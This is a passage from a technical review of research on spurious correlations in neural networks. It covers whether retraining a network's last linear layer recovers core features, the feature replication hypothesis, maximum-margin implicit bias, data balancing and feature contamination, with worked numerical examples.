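If the head is the main problem, methods such as group DRO may succeed by fixing the head, even though they train every layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this on four image and two text datasets in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks with ERM and several robust methods, then replaced each network's head with one fitted to balanced validation data. If a robust method's advantage came from a better backbone, it should remain after the head is replaced.

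On Waterbirds, a new head raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. After the change, no robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset. The best group DRO networks gained almost nothing from a new head, except on satellite images, where the new head could also adapt to photographs from later years. Their original heads were already close to the best that a linear classifier could do.

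Training settings had a similar effect. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did worst with their original heads, about 5 points below the best setting, but did best with new heads. Robust methods often need early stopping because their worst-group accuracy falls late in training, but a new head recovered most of the accuracy lost to longer training. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the head may shift its weight towards the spurious feature late in training while the backbone preserves the core feature.

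On chest X-rays, however, a new head often brought no improvement. The task there is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature is a drain used to treat it. The original head already seemed to weight the features well.

### What pretraining and architecture contribute

Changing the backbone had a much larger effect than changing the training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite images and X-rays, varying the architecture and pretraining. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy with a new head rose roughly in line with average accuracy on ordinary test data. With the original heads, the relation was looser, and many Waterbirds networks scored around 20% in the worst group despite differing in average accuracy. Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed similar patterns. The best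 results, 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, came from ConvNext Large, a convolutional network pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet.

Much of this success on Waterbirds owes nothing to training on Waterbirds. ConvNext Large reached 94.0% with a new head before it had seen the training set and 94.3% afterwards. Its pretraining data had included many of the same bird species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues themselves advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. Results from Kirichenko and colleagues for a ResNet-50 help to separate the contributions (worst-group accuracy, original head → new head):

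| Training of the backbone | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the full training set | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| ImageNet, then the training set without its minority groups | 31.9% → 89.9% | 21.7% → 89.0% |
| The full training set only | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | new head: 88.7% | new head: 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, the second row is weaker evidence for the view than it looks, because ImageNet pretraining alone gives nearly the same result and a backbone without it gives a poor one. The Waterbirds training set is probably too small for a network to learn bird features from scratch. The row otherwise looks like the best evidence for the view, since its backbones were trained on data with no exceptions to the spurious correlation.

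CelebA provides stronger support. On a backbone trained only on CelebA's much larger training set, a new head reaches 85.0%, compared with 39.8% for the original head. Standard training on biased data therefore gave the backbone features that a linear head can use to recognise hair colour, but the head trained with it used them poorly.

### Why the head neglects a feature it could use

The view explains why replacing the head can fix a classifier in minutes, but not why the original head misused the features. Kirichenko and colleagues note that their findings largely reduce the problem of spurious features to fitting the best linear head to a given representation, which they leave to future research. Rosenfeld and colleagues also start from a trained representation. The experiments of Izmailov and colleagues identify settings, such as weight decay, that affect how well the head uses the features,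 but they do not explain why it favours the spurious one.

The example of swans and bears shows why this needs explaining. Suppose again that one unit is +1 or −1 for colour and another is +1 or −1 for shape, and that the two agree on every training image. A maximum-margin head minimises w₁² + w₂² while keeping w₁ + w₂ at 1 or more. The solution is w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, with a squared norm of 0.5, whereas a head that uses colour alone needs a weight of 1 and has a squared norm of 1. The maximum-margin head therefore gives a polar bear a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is a tie. Gradient descent on the head, starting from zero, would also keep the two weights equal at every step, because the units have identical values on the training data.

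Exceptions in the training data should make the head favour shape, since only shape classifies them correctly. A large network can instead fit the exceptions one by one, which removes this reason to favour shape but does not explain why the head would favour colour. Gradient starvation could explain it if the backbone learned colour first, because the gradient would already be small by the time a shape unit appeared. This explanation is less convincing for a pretrained backbone, which may contain both features before the head has learned anything. In that case, the head would favour colour only if the representation encoded the two features differently, for instance at different scales or in different numbers of units.

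## The feature replication account

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the linear head's bias towards simple features to the number of units that carry each feature. Under their feature replication hypothesis, the backbone learns both simple and complex features, but stores the simple ones in many units and the complex ones in few. The head tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, which spreads its weight over all the useful units. A feature with many copies therefore gets a large total weight, and accuracy drops when that feature changes in the test data.

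This would explain why there is evidence for both earlier views. Randomising shape changes few of the network's outputs because shape has little weight, but a new head can still recover shape from the representation. It would also explain why colour has more influence than shape on how the head classifies the swans and bears. With one unit for each feature, the two classes tied for a polar bear, but with three units for colour and one for shape, a maximum-margin head gives each of the four units a weight of 1/4. The polar bear then scores 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5, so the network classifies it as a swan.

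To illustrate the hypothesis, Addepalli and colleagues describe a ResNet in which 462 of the 512 units might capture colour and the other 50 shape. These numbers are a made-up example, not an experimental result. They also state their claim about complex features cautiously. In the abstracts of both the first version and the 2023 conference version, *Feature Reconstruction From Outputs Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, they write only that complex features "might not be replicated".

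### Counting units on Coloured MNIST

The actual count comes from a much smaller network, trained on a two-digit version of Coloured MNIST. Each training image shows a handwritten 1 on a red background or a 5 on a green one. The red and green ranges overlap slightly, and both digits are equally likely in the overlap, so shape predicts every label, while colour predicts almost all of them. If the colours are spread evenly over their ranges, about 3% of the images fall in the overlap, and a classifier using only colour could reach about 98% accuracy. In the test images, the background colour is random.

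Addepalli and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network with 32 units in its representation and a single output score. Of these units, 26 had a correlation above 90% with the image's colour (colour units), 4 had a correlation above 90% with its shape (shape units), and 2 met neither threshold. The colour units had an average correlation of 0.81 with the network's output, and the shape units 0.61. The network was 99.9% accurate on images like those it was trained on and 59.1% accurate on images with random colours, where a classifier that used only colour would be right about half the time.

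The accuracy of 99.9% is slightly higher than colour alone should allow, so the network probably used shape at least when the colour was ambiguous. This fits the hypothesis, under which complex features get a small weight rather than none.

The unit labels are only meaningful if they come from images in which colour and shape vary separately. On the training images the two nearly always agree, so a unit that tracked one would also correlate strongly with the other. The paper reports the units' correlations with the output on the test images, but does not clearly state which images were used for the correlations with colour and shape. If colour and shape varied separately in those images, a threshold on any one of the four shape units should classify most of the test images correctly, far more than the network's own output did.

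A threshold of 90% also includes fairly loose copies, since two units that barely pass it could have a correlation as low as 0.62 with each other. Addepalli and colleagues plotted the correlations between all 32 units and found blocks of units that vary together, which suggests that many of the copies are closer than that.

This is one set of counts from one small network with two classes, and accounts of the experiment differ. *Towards neural networks robust to distributions shifts*, a set of slides by co-author Netrapalli, gives the same counts and correlations but describes a three-layer network that distinguishes a red 0 from a yellow 1. Netrapalli may have simplified the example for the talk. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) provides some independent support for the general pattern, as it also found that networks encode complex features less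 redundantly.

### Why the head tends towards the maximum margin

The other half of the hypothesis concerns the head. The cross-entropy loss has no explicit margin term, and when the training data are separable, many heads can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent still approaches the maximum-margin classifier.

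The theorem has three main conditions:

1. Some linear classifier separates the training examples perfectly.
2. The inputs to the classifier are fixed. For a linear head, this means that the backbone no longer changes.
3. The loss falls exponentially as an example's score on the correct side grows, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses do.

The step size must also be small enough, but the starting weights do not matter. After t steps, the weights are

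w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the vector with the smallest squared norm ‖w‖² for which y·⟨w, f(x)⟩ ≥ 1 on every training example. For almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the growing first term eventually determines the direction of the weights. Only the direction matters for the predicted class. The distance from the closest example to the boundary is its score divided by the norm of the weights, so with the lowest score fixed at 1, the smallest weights give the largest margin.

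The reason lies in how much each example contributes to the gradient. The weights grow without limit because the loss never reaches zero. As the scores grow with them, the factor behind gradient starvation begins to weight each example by roughly e^(−s), where s is its score on the correct side. An example with a score of 5 then contributes about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. If the weights double, the scores become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the examples with the lowest scores, the support vectors, have any noticeable influence. The weights become a sum of these examples with non-negative coefficients, which also characterises the maximum-margin solution.

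Convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the direction of the weights and that of ŵ shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs and found that the norm of the last layer was still growing at the end, long after the training error had reached zero. The norm rose from 13.6 after 50 epochs to 27.5 after 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

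The theorem therefore applies only loosely to a network in ordinary training, where the backbone keeps changing and training usually stops long before the head is close to its limit. Soudry and colleagues limit the claim for deep networks to special cases, such as when the last hidden layer becomes fixed and separable. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights also means that the solution is generally not the maximum-margin classifier, unless the penalty is vanishingly small.

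The choice of optimiser also affects the margin. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that it tends towards the largest max-norm margin, which is measured using the size of the largest weight instead of the Euclidean norm. This analysis leaves out a small constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) included it in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* and found that Adam first comes close to the largest max-norm margin and reaches a good Euclidean margin only much later. With a learning rate proportional to 1/t, this delay grows exponentially as the constant shrinks.

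These results are for training on all examples at once. Stochastic gradient descent is biased toward the Euclidean margin at any batch size, but Adam's bias toward the max-norm margin does not hold at every batch size. In the experiments of *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam with one example per step ended up closer to the Euclidean solution than full-batch Adam did.

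### What copies do to a maximum-margin head

Addepalli and colleagues worked out the effect of copies in an example with two features. The label y is +1 or −1, and the features are

x₁ = y + n₁ and x₂ = y + n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are independent noise, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. Each feature alone is enough to separate the classes, and both are equally easy to use. The hardest training example for the positive class is x₁ = x₂ = 0.5. To give it a score of at least 1, a head needs w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2, and the weights with the smallest squared norm that satisfy this are w₁ = w₂ = 1.

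Now suppose the representation holds d copies of x₁ and one of x₂. The hardest example has the value 0.5 in all d + 1 units, so the weights must add up to at least 2. For a given sum, the squared norm is smallest when all the weights are equal, so each is 2/(d + 1). These weights also satisfy the constraint for every other example, because the values in those examples are at least as large on the correct side. The simple feature x₁ therefore gets a total weight of 2d/(d + 1), which is d times the weight of 2/(d + 1) on x₂.

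The same argument works when both features have copies. With 26 copies of x₁ and 4 of x₂, as in the Coloured MNIST network, each of the 30 units gets a weight of 2/30. The total weight is 52/30 ≈ 1.73 for colour and 8/30 ≈ 0.27 for shape.

A positive example whose colour is reversed, with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, has a score of −1.73 + 0.27 = −1.47 (calculated before rounding), so the head misclassifies it. Even with the most favourable noise, which gives x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 1.5, the score is −0.47 and the head still misclassifies the example.

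If the head instead gave both features the same total weight, as it would without the extra copies, the example would score −1 + 1 = 0, a tie that noise would resolve correctly half the time. To classify every reversed example correctly, the head would have to give shape more than three times the weight of colour. Undoing the replication therefore does not make the head ignore the spurious feature. These training data cannot show which feature is spurious, because colour and shape predict the label equally well.

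Equal weights do better when the spurious feature becomes uninformative than when it is reversed. Addepalli and colleagues tested this kind of shift on simulated data by centring the replicated feature on zero for both classes. A head with equal total weights then classifies every example correctly, because the noise is never large enough to outweigh the other feature. With five copies of the uninformative feature and one of the other, a maximum-margin head would get 30% of the examples wrong. The distinction matters for their proposed penalty, the Feature Reconstruction Regularizer (FRR), which leads to equal total weights in this two-feature example.

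The Coloured MNIST results favour colour less strongly than the calculation would imply. If the units were exact copies of two equally scaled features that vary independently in the test images, weights of 1.73 and 0.27 would give the output a correlation of about 0.99 with colour and 0.15 with shape. The measured correlations were 0.81 and 0.61, a ratio of roughly 1.3 to 1 instead of 6.5 to 1.

The overlap between the colours may account for part of this difference. Colour cannot separate the training images in the overlap, so a head that classifies them correctly needs a larger weight on shape than in the two-feature example. The head may also have been far from the maximum margin when training stopped, or the shape units may have had a larger scale than the colour units. The experiment agrees with the hypothesis about which feature the head prefers, but the number of copies alone does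 not predict how strongly the head prefers it.

### Copies and scale

The scale of the units matters because, to a maximum-margin head, many copies of a feature are equivalent to a single unit with larger values. Suppose the head is to give a feature a total weight of v. With n exact copies, the cheapest way is to give each a weight of v/n, and the sum of squares is

n · (v/n)² = v²/n.

With a single unit whose values are s times as large, the head needs a weight of v/s, whose square is v²/s². This equals v²/n, the sum of squared weights for n unscaled copies, when s = √n. The 26 colour units therefore act like one unit scaled by √26 ≈ 5.1, and the 4 shape units like one scaled by 2. If the copies have different scales s₁, s₂, …, the smallest sum of squared weights is v² divided by the sum of the squared scales.

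The number of units alone therefore does not determine how the head weights each feature. The correlations that Addepalli and colleagues used to identify colour and shape units do not depend on the units' scale. If four shape units had values about 2.5 times as large as those of the 26 colour units, the head would need the same weight norm to use either feature, and a maximum-margin head in the two-feature example would weight both equally. Conversely, a head could favour colour in a representation with one unit for each feature if the colour unit had the larger scale.

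The equivalence also holds for a penalty on the squared weights, which is the same sum of squares, and for gradient descent from the first step. Exact copies have the same value on every image, so they receive the same gradient, and the total weight on a feature with n copies grows n times as fast as it would with one. A single unit scaled by √n has a gradient √n times as large, and each change in its weight moves the score √n times as far, so its contribution to the score also grows n times as fast. The slow convergence in Soudry and colleagues' theorem is therefore less of a problem for the hypothesis than it seems. In the two-feature example, a head that starts from zero already favours colour by 26 to 4 after one step.

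Switching to Adam would not remove the effect. If training minimizes the largest single weight, a total weight of v spread evenly over n copies has a largest weight of only v/n, so the n copies act like one unit scaled by n instead of √n. In the two-feature example, the weights are the same as before, because making them all equal also minimizes the largest one.

### Margins in the input and in the representation

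The hypothesis seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Shah and colleagues that simplicity bias comes "at the cost of margin". On their slab datasets, a classifier that used all d features would have a margin on the order of √d, so an attacker would have to change many features to alter its predictions. But a change whose size did not grow with d was enough to make the networks they trained misclassify examples. They also searched for a single perturbation that would make a network misclassify as many examples as possible. On LMS-5, 99.6% of this perturbation fell on the one linear feature, and on MNIST-CIFAR, 99.3% fell on the digit.

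Netrapalli, a co-author of both papers, presents in another set of slides, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, both the claim that simplicity bias leads to a smaller margin and the claim that training converges to the maximum-margin solution. Both can be true, as with the two margins in Morwani and colleagues' proof, because Shah and colleagues measured the margin in the input, whereas the head maximises it in the representation.

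The two-feature example makes the difference visible. With 26 copies of colour and 4 of shape, the margins of the two heads discussed above are:

| Head | Total weight on colour | Total weight on shape | Margin in the representation | Margin in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 1.73 | 0.27 | 2.74 | 0.57 |
| Equal total weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 0.71 |

The maximum-margin head has a larger margin in the representation but a smaller one in the input. A small change to the colour of an image moves all 26 copies, so it moves the representation about 5.1 times as far as the input. A change of the same size to shape moves the representation only twice as far as the input. The boundary can therefore be far from every example in the representation even when a small change in colour would move an example across it. With only two features, the loss of margin in the input is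 modest. Shah and colleagues' datasets had 50 features, so a network that relied on one of them lost much more margin.

Netrapalli also reports an experiment on robustness to small changes in the input. One network was trained on images in which colour predicted the label perfectly, and another on images in which shape did. Both reached 99% accuracy on unaltered images, but on images altered to cause errors, accuracy fell to 53% for the colour network and 85% for the shape network. This is consistent with a short distance to the decision boundary along the colour feature, but Netrapalli does not report how many copies of each feature the two networks had.

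Measuring margins in different spaces removes the contradiction, but it does not show that the networks of Shah and colleagues had learned the slabs. Replication makes the weight on a complex feature small but never zero, yet randomising the slabs in LMS-5 hardly changed the scores of fully connected networks. If 10 of the 100 hidden units in such a network had carried slab features at the same scale as the rest, a maximum-margin head like the one in the two-feature example would have given those units a tenth of the total weight, and randomising the slabs should have changed the scores noticeably. The better explanation is still that those networks learned little or nothing about the slabs.

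## How much accuracy a new linear head can recover

When a classifier fails on shifted data, a new linear head may recover part of the lost accuracy, but recovering the rest requires a better backbone. The two views differ on which part is larger. Addepalli and colleagues measured both parts in networks trained from scratch on a dataset where the simple feature is a digit and the complex feature is a photograph.

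### Dividing the gap on MNIST-CIFAR-10

The MNIST-CIFAR-10 dataset extends Shah and colleagues' two-class stacked images to ten classes. Each example pairs a handwritten digit with a photograph from the CIFAR-10 class of the same number, so every 0 comes with a photograph of one kind of object, every 1 with another, and so on. Either the digit or the photograph is therefore enough to predict the label.

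The digit and the photograph go into separate ResNet-18 backbones, each of which produces 512 units, and a single linear head computes the class scores from all 1,024. To measure accuracy on the photographs alone, where guessing would give 10%, Addepalli and colleagues replace each digit unit with its average over all the MNIST images. The digit units then add the same amount to a given class score for every image, so only the photograph can distinguish one example from another.

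| Backbones | Head | Accuracy from photographs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Trained with the backbones | 51.9% |
| The same, frozen | Refitted on the same data | 52.7% |
| The same, frozen | Refitted with digits paired at random | 65.1% |
| Trained from scratch with digits paired at random | Trained with the backbones | 88.5% |

Refitting the head on the original data barely helps, because the digits still predict every label. Refitting it on data that pairs digits and photographs at random forces it to use the photographs, and accuracy rises to 65.1%. The last row shows how well the same architecture can classify the photographs when the digits are useless from the start of training.

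Standard training falls 36.6 points short of this upper limit (88.5 − 51.9). A new head recovers 13.2 of those points (36%) but cannot recover the other 23.4 (64%). Both views are partly right in this experiment, because the original head underused the photograph units and those units were also much worse than they could have been. Gradient starvation is a plausible reason the units were worse, since both backbones learn from the same loss.

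Different tests may partly explain the gap between the 51.9% figure and the result of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored the photographs completely. Shah and colleagues swapped in digits from other examples, and a conflicting digit can override a photograph that has little weight. An averaged digit is the same for every image, so even a small weight on the photograph can decide the class.

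The exact split is uncertain. The averaged digit units may favour some classes over others, which would lower the original head's score even if it weighted the photographs well, and so make the recoverable part look too large. On the other hand, Addepalli and colleagues fitted the new head for only 20 epochs, using photographs on which the backbone had already trained for 500. A head fitted to images the backbone was not trained on, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' DFR method, might recover more. The comparison also lacks a head fitted to an untrained backbone, so it does not show how much of the 65.1% is due to training the backbone.

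The split also may not apply to pretrained networks. These backbones started from random weights and had to learn features of photographs from data in which the digits alone predicted every label. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet already has many such features before training on the new task. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that new heads did far better on a backbone trained only on ImageNet than on one trained only on Waterbirds. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' "cheating" comparison, which also used pretrained networks, training a new head usually gave nearly the same accuracy as retraining the whole network.

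Recovery also depends on the complexity of the neglected feature. A digit's shape is far easier to learn than the content of a photograph. When colour always matched the class in Kirichenko and colleagues' Coloured MNIST, a new head recovered about 82% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between the original head and a network trained without the correlation. This figure is only loosely comparable with results from the averaging test, because the original head has to classify images with conflicting colours when worst-group accuracy is measured, but not in the averaging test.

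### What balanced data contribute

DFR both refits the head and balances the groups in the data used to refit it. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of these two changes in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Some of them had earlier found that refitting improved accuracy on the worst group even when the held-out data seemed as imbalanced as the training data, which they called a "free lunch".

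Their first explanation was neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class converge on the class average. Majority groups would dominate these averages and bias the original head. Held-out examples do not collapse in the same way, so a head fitted to them might approach a maximum-margin classifier that treats the groups more equally.

To test this, Hill and colleagues tracked a measure that compares the variation within classes with the variation between class averages and falls to zero under complete collapse. They used ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds and CelebA, and pretrained BERT language networks on CivilComments (detecting toxic comments) and MultiNLI (the contradiction task mentioned earlier). The measure did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values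 on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

The margin part of the explanation also lacked support, and Hill and colleagues rejected their hypothesis. The refitted heads had not converged to the maximum-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group also predicted that group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

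They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, the network without a refitted head also trained on the held-out examples. Refitting the head significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and lowered it when they were less balanced.

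Worst-group accuracy after refitting was also close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio. The correlation between the two was above 0.99 at every ratio on CivilComments and about 0.9 or higher on Waterbirds. It was weaker on MultiNLI, at 0.74 to 0.87, and varied widely on CelebA, from 0.35 to 0.93. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size, so perfect balance was not always best.

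For pretrained networks, the finding that data balance matters most tends to support the view that the backbone has learned the core feature. If a new head on a backbone trained with imbalanced data does about as well as a whole network trained with balanced data, the imbalance has done little damage to the backbone. The new head still has to be trained on balanced data so that it doesn't rely on the spurious feature.

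Hill and colleagues also explained why refitting the head had appeared to help in the earlier study. Its Waterbirds result used validation images, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. On CelebA and CivilComments, it had balanced the classes by sampling the rarer one more often, which made the original networks unusually poor and left more room for improvement. Without any balancing, refitting the head made worst-group accuracy worse or left it about the same on all four datasets.

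Automatic feature reweighting, which needs no group labels, also balances the groups indirectly. It gives more weight to held-out examples where the original network gave the correct class a low probability, and many of these belong to minority groups.

On CelebA, giving errors on the rarer class more weight during standard training led to very poor worst-group accuracy. Fitting a new head to class-balanced data raised that accuracy to the level of the best class-balanced network, so the weighting had damaged the head far more than the backbone's features.

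Hill and colleagues repeated the image experiments with a small vision transformer and found the same patterns. But all their networks were pretrained, so the experiments do not show whether a backbone trained from scratch would preserve the core feature as well. Last-layer retraining relies on standard training to learn both core and spurious features, and Hill and colleagues list how this happens as an open question.

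### How to weight a small retraining set

A head can also perform below its potential because the retraining set is small. DFR makes this worse by discarding examples to balance the groups. An alternative is to keep all the examples and multiply the loss on the rarer ones by a weight. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) calculates the best weight for two classes of unequal size.

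If data are unlimited, the weight should equal the ratio of the class sizes. At the other extreme, a head with more units than examples can usually separate the data perfectly, and weighting then has little effect on where training ends. Stromberg and colleagues studied the range between these cases. Let δ be the number of units divided by the number of retraining examples, and let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the rarer and the more common class. For a squared loss and Gaussian representations, the weight that equalises the two error rates is

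π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ).

If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per unit, then δ = 0.2 and the weight is 4 + 3 · 0.2/0.2 = 7, instead of the usual 4. When δ reaches 2π₊, which is 0.4 here, no finite weight makes the two classes' error rates equal. The rarer class then always has the higher error rate, and the best weight is unbounded.

Their formulas also give the increase in error from discarding data. With the same numbers and class averages on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 2, the optimal weight gives an error of about 5.5% in both classes. Cutting the common class down to the size of the rarer one raises the error to about 9.1%. The representation is identical in both cases, so low accuracy after refitting on a small balanced set does not by itself show that the backbone lacks the feature.

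Stromberg and colleagues tested the weights on CelebA, with straight hair as the label, and on a CIFAR-10 task with ten times as many trucks as planes. They first had to estimate how many dimensions the representation effectively used, because a few directions contained almost all the variance. Three directions were enough to account for 99% of it on CelebA, and two were enough on CIFAR-10. Using these estimates, their weights gave a lower worst-class error than weighting by the ratio of class sizes when only 20 examples were available.

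The analysis concerns class imbalance, not spurious correlations. It assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, and its estimate of the number of dimensions is a rule of thumb. It is useful here mainly as a warning against judging the backbone's quality by the performance of a head retrained on one small dataset.

### Units that mix core and spurious features

Refitting works best if core and spurious features occupy different units, since the head can then keep the core units and drop the spurious ones. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined individual units on Waterbirds and on a dataset of skin images labelled malignant or benign. Coloured patches stuck to the skin appear in nearly half of the benign training images but in none of the malignant ones. To create the missing group, they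 pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

| Skin images | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy improves from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before refitting. After refitting, the lowest accuracy in any group is 77.7%, for benign images without a patch, so worst-group accuracy as usually measured rises by 13 points, not 21.

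The patches also still seem to affect predictions. With the new head, accuracy is 18 points higher for benign images with a patch than for those without one, and 13 points higher for malignant images. A classifier that used only the lesion should not show the second difference, unless the pasted patches covered part of the lesion or the two sets of images differed in difficulty. The new head may have learned to recognise pasted patches, which occurred only on malignant images in the balanced data.

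The new head set 96% of its weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues compared the units it kept with those it dropped, using activation maps, which highlight the image regions a unit responds to. Some units responded only to the lesion and others only to patches or the edges of the image. A third, mixed kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. The new head dropped many of the patch units but kept some of the mixed ones.

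This evidence is suggestive at best. The maps in the paper show a few examples, not a count of each kind of unit, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate. They also caution against generalising from one medical dataset, and the balanced set had only 240 images. Still, mixed units would explain how a new head could greatly improve accuracy while remaining sensitive to the spurious feature.

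*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) gives a theory of when such mixtures are harmful. The harm depends on two kinds of noise. Core noise is randomness in the label that the core feature cannot explain, such as a wrongly labelled bird. Spurious noise is randomness in the spurious feature given the label, such as a waterbird on land. The theory assumes a two-layer linear network trained with a squared loss on unlimited data. At test time, the spurious feature becomes pure noise and the network gets a new head.

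The lowest training loss comes from using both features. The share of the weight that goes to the core feature is

α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu),

where η²_core and η²_spu are the variances of the two kinds of noise. If the core noise has half the standard deviation of the spurious noise, α is 0.8. If it has twice the standard deviation, α is only 0.2.

Suppose a single unit mixes the core signal with weight α = 0.2 and the spurious signal with weight 0.8. To restore the core signal to full strength, a new head has to multiply the unit by 5, which also turns the spurious part into noise with weight 0.8 · 5 = 4. A smaller multiplier admits less noise but leaves the core signal too weak. With α = 0.8, the multiplier is 1.25 and the noise has weight 0.25.

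Ye and colleagues prove corresponding bounds for wider representations. When core noise is smaller than spurious noise, the test loss after refitting is at most 1 + η²_core/η²_spu times the lowest possible loss, plus a term that vanishes with longer training. In the favourable example above, this multiple is 1.25. When core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound on the test loss. In the unfavourable example, this bound can be as high as three times the lowest possible loss, depending on the weights the network has learned.

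Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in ImageNet-pretrained networks on Dominoes, a dataset of stacked images. When the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, standard training improved the accuracy of a refitted head. When the core feature was noisier, the refitted head was less accurate after training than with the original pretrained features. Pretraining therefore does not guarantee that a new head can recover the core feature, because later training can overwrite that feature. Ye and colleagues class Waterbirds as a case where training should help, with no core noise and 5% spurious noise, although Hill and colleagues note that some of its labels are wrong.

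One proposed remedy, Freeze then Train, first finds the most prominent features without using labels and freezes them, then trains the remaining features with labels as usual. A new head fitted to the test environment can use features from both sets. On three datasets with spurious correlations, the method outperformed others by an average of 1.4, 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points.

The theory does not involve complexity, since both features are linear and differ only in how reliable they are. It also cannot easily explain the 23.4 points that a new head failed to recover on MNIST-CIFAR-10, because the digit and the photograph both match the label there and so have little noise in the theory's sense. The difference in complexity remains the more likely cause.

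### Failures without a spurious correlation

Balanced data address a network's reliance on features that predict the label in training but not at test time. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks can also fail because they learn features that never predicted the label.

Suppose grass is equally common in photographs of swans and bears. A hidden unit that mostly responds to swans gets most of its gradient from swan photographs. Many of these contain grass, so gradient descent strengthens the unit's weight on grass along with its weight on swans. In a linear network, the bear photographs would push the grass weight equally in the opposite direction, cancelling the effect. ReLU units prevent this cancellation because they get no gradient from examples on which they are inactive.

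Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in a ReLU network with one hidden layer trained by stochastic gradient descent. In their data, the core features predict every label perfectly, and the background features are independent of the label and lie in separate directions. The network classifies new examples from the training distribution well but fails when the background features change sign, even with weight decay.

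Balancing the groups would not help, since the background is already balanced between the classes. A new head may not be enough either. If a changed background pushes a ReLU unit's input below zero, the unit outputs zero however strong its core signal is, and the head cannot recover that signal from the unit.

To see whether real networks fail in ways that spurious correlations do not explain, Zhang and colleagues trained student networks to imitate good representations. Each student had the same architecture as its pretrained teacher but started from random weights, and it learned to reproduce the teacher's representation. One teacher was CLIP, an image network known for its robustness to distribution shift. The researchers then fitted a linear head to each representation using only data from the training distribution. They used six teachers and eight datasets with natural shifts.

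The students roughly matched their teachers on ordinary test data but did much worse on shifted data. The comparison measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a standard network with the same accuracy on ordinary data would achieve. On the five ImageNet-based datasets, the students closed only about half the gap between standard networks and the teachers. They did even worse on DomainNet and on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs. Spurious correlations in the teacher's representation are unlikely to explain this difference, because they should affect both teacher and student.

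The students' representations must differ from their teachers' on shifted images, but the students may still have the core features. Zhang and colleagues fitted every head to the training distribution. A head that also used data from the test domain, like Rosenfeld and colleagues' "cheating" head, might close part of the remaining gap. The proof covers only a small network and a severe shift in which every background feature reverses its sign, so the share of real failures caused by contamination is unknown.

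## Whether simple features are copied more than complex ones

According to the replication account, the head favors simple features because of how the backbone stores them. Evidence about storage could support three increasingly strong claims. The weakest is redundancy, which means that many units carry the same information. Selective redundancy is a stronger claim, that simple features have more copies than complex ones. The strongest is that simple features differ from complex ones in the number of copies and not in scale.

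The account holds only if simple features are copied more than complex ones. If every feature had the same number of copies, the head would balance colour and shape just as it would without any copies. A maximum-margin head treats n copies of a unit like one unit scaled by √n, but some other heads treat copies and scale differently. Kirichenko and colleagues' DFR method, for example, penalises the sum of the absolute weights. A total weight of v incurs a penalty of v whether it is on one unit or split across 26 copies, but a unit with five times the scale has the same effect with a penalty of only v/5. This head therefore favours features with a larger scale, but not features with more copies.

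### What the Coloured MNIST count leaves open

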